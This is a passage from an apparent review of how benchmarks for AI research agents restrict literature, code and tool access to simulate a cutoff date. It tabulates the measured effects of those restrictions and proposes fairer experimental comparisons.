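|---|---|---|
| Full texts | Search tools and collections limited to abstracts | Better retrieval for 46.6% of *Dictyostelium* queries with weak abstracts; little effect on overall quality in *Affinage* |
| Articles that need a subscription | Many snapshots, and live search without a login | 40 and 64 fewer articles out of 102 for two agents |
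| Pages that the crawl missed | Web snapshots | An average of about 0.03 in Deep Research Bench, mixed with other effects |
| Following citations forward | Tools that remove lists of citing papers, and collections without citation links | Not separated from other effects |
| Code | Most scholarly search tools and collections of papers | Mixed results when testers supplied code and papers together |
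| Recent tools and later work | Every method with a cutoff | Part of PACE's gain from live search, in an unknown proportion |
| Asking colleagues | All of these methods, and live search too | Interviews describe the practice but not its effect on results |

Lists of citing papers can also lead to legitimate work. In the invented coding-model example, a researcher working before the cutoff could have used such a list to find a February paper that cites a 2024 paper. BioStudyBench's tool removes all these lists, so it also prevents this search. To measure the loss, a tester could give half of the agents a list of citing papers filtered by date and compare their results with those of the other half.

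The value of code is also uncertain. OWE-Bench did not test it, because agents could not download code in either condition. The mixed results in *When AI Designs AI* are inconclusive, because agents received papers and code together and opened very little of the material. A fairer test would provide papers in both conditions and working code in only one, and use the logs to check that agents ran the code.

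Whether losing recent tools is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. If an agent has to rediscover a result from 2023, it should not have a software library from 2025, since the original team did not have it. But if the tester wants to know how useful the agent would be in a laboratory today, the same restriction makes the agent look less capable than it is, so the two purposes need separate scores.

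Even with live search, an agent has less help than many researchers have, because no search tool gives it colleagues to ask. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), people who work on drug development said they relied mainly on PubMed and Google Scholar, but also on professional networks and conference material. A colleague may know that a method failed in another laboratory, or that a published protocol leaves out an important step, and much of this never appears in print.

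A tester could estimate the value of this help by letting some agents ask an expert in the field a few questions. If the source paper has been published, the expert may already know the result and reveal it by accident. Unpublished tasks, such as those Kirgis and colleagues used, would reduce this risk if the expert had no contact with the original team.
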